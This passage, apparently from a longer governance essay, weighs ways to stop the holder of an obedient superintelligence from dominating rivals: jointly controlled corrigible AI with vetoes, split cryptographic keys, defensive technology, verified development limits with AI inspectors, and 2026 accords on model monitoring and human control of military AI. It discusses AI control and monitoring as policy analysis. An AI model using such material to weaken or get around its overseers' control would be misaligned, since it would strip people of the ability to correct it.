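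I think Harms has the better case while people still know little about how to give an AI good values, because a mistaken rule that nobody can change could be as permanent as a tyrant. This is a reason to keep the AI correctable, but it doesn't require giving one party sole control over the corrections. Corrigibility conflicts with binding promises because the AI obeys only the holder. An AI that obeyed the holder and the holder's rivals jointly could remain correctable, and the holder could not break its promise alone.

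### Sharing control

If several states formed a joint principal and each could veto its orders, the final premise of the argument from fear would fail, at least for those states, because the holder would no longer have a power that nobody could check. Harms's five principals would also need to agree, but they would be individuals chosen for their character, whereas states could back their vetoes with their own power.

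Shared control has a small precedent in the American Thor nuclear missiles stationed in Britain in the early 1960s. Launching them required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American, so neither country could use them alone. But the United States had many other weapons that Britain could not veto. A shared superintelligence would similarly protect the partners only if none of them had another one of its own.

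It would also matter which decisions members could veto. If each member can block any new order, then once the group has started a surveillance system, a single member can keep it running forever by blocking the order to end it. If the system instead needs every member's consent each year, any member can end it. This protects people better from permanent control but makes it hard to keep even a necessary measure. If five members each have an independent 90 per cent chance of consenting each year, the measure has about a 59 per cent chance of lasting another year and about a 21 per cent chance of lasting three.

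Deadlock is therefore the obvious new risk, and a holder that feared a sudden attack would dislike it. More people could also steal the system. If each of five members kept a full copy with a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 4.9 per cent. Cryptographers can reduce this risk by splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five parts are needed to use it. If the thefts were independent, a thief would then have about a 0.001 per cent chance each year of getting enough parts.

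But a cryptographic lock would not stop soldiers from seizing the building where the computers run. The members could put the computers in a country that none of them controlled, as in Patell and Guest's escrow proposal, but then they would have to trust that country.

Countries outside the group would have no veto. Five powers that had stopped fearing each other might find it easier to agree on suppressing everyone else, since outsiders could no longer appeal to one of them for protection against another. To reach an agreement, the leading state would also have to give up sole control before it knew whether the others would comply. The same problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

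### Making rivals less dangerous

Better defences would not change the first two premises, because a worse actor might still catch up. But catching up would no longer be enough to win, so the holder would have less reason to fear an irreversible loss.

The effect could be large. In the earlier comparison of selfish and impartial holders, the impartial holder suppressed its rivals if the chance of a worse actor winning was above about 2.2 per cent. If new defences would stop 90 per cent of attempts to win, it would suppress them only if the chance of an attempt was above about 22 per cent. If the defences would stop 98 per cent, it would not suppress them even if an attempt were certain.

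Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and more secure software. Many of these also work without a central authority. An air filter that removes viruses protects a school no matter who owns the filter, and its maker gains little power over the pupils.

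But a defence that protects only the holder can make everyone else less safe. A country that could stop every missile could attack without fear of retaliation. The holder could offer to share the defence, but rivals might not believe the offer. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously when the United States would not even share equipment for dairies.

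Sharing defences can also spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers who test a vaccine against a possible engineered disease may learn how to make the disease. This risk is smallest for general protections such as clean air, which reveal little about any particular weapon, and greater for AI systems that find weaknesses. A rival superintelligence might also win in ways that air filters and software patches couldn't stop, such as by outgrowing everyone else's economy.

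Still, the holder can begin defence without anyone's agreement, an advantage the other proposals lack. Defence also lowers r, the fear that would keep a decent but frightened state from promising restraint.

### Limits that everyone can check

The first premise, that the holder may lose its lead, would fail if nobody could build a more powerful system in secret. Verified limits on AI development could prevent that, but only if inspectors found secret projects before they produced anything dangerous. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a given project. About 7 per cent of projects that need a year would finish undetected, rising to about 51 per cent if better algorithms cut the time needed to three months.

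A limit could therefore be safe when states signed it and unsafe a few years later. States could inspect more closely, but that would bring back the problem of spreading surveillance. They could also ban research on better algorithms, but inspectors would find that research harder to detect than chips, which they can count.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could examine secret records and report only whether its host had broken the rules, so the host would reveal less to its enemies. But if the inspector were corrigible to only one side, the other would have to assume it was also a spy, so the inspector would need a joint principal too.

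Inspections can also help an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be open about their data centres partly so that the threat of sabotage restrains them all. A state that accepts this openness has to trust its rivals to sabotage only projects that break the rules.

Limits are most attractive before anyone has a superintelligence, since every party then gives up something similar. Once one exists, its holder would have to shut it down, share it, or keep it while forbidding everyone else to build another. The last option would remove the holder's fear of being overtaken by making its dominance permanent. If the holder agreed to shut its system down, it and its rivals would still have to worry about each other's hidden copies.

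### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the agreements governments made in 2026 comes close to shared control or verified limits. The White House accord of 29 September is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and six companies signed it. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results.

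Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". In Quek's terms, it mostly ties the companies' hands, because breaking it would embarrass them. It is aimed at AI systems that behave dangerously, and it would do little to restrain the people who control an obedient system.

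On 3 December the signatories met administration officials to discuss putting the accord into effect. Besides agreeing dates for hiring auditors and introducing controls, the companies said they would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to Reuters. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence discussed here.)

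The United States and China made some progress in September, when they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could help prevent accidents and stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But as the governments have described them, neither the dialogue nor the channel would let one country inspect the other's projects or veto their use.

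Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

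Such a rule could make an accidental war less likely. It would not restrain a holder who seeks domination out of fear, because in that case humans give the orders and the AI carries them out.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). His opposition makes verified limits unlikely while he is in office, though the two governments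 might still agree on narrower rules.

The two leaders expected to meet once more in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen, Trump had told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so even if Xi believed him completely, the assurance would cover little more than two years.
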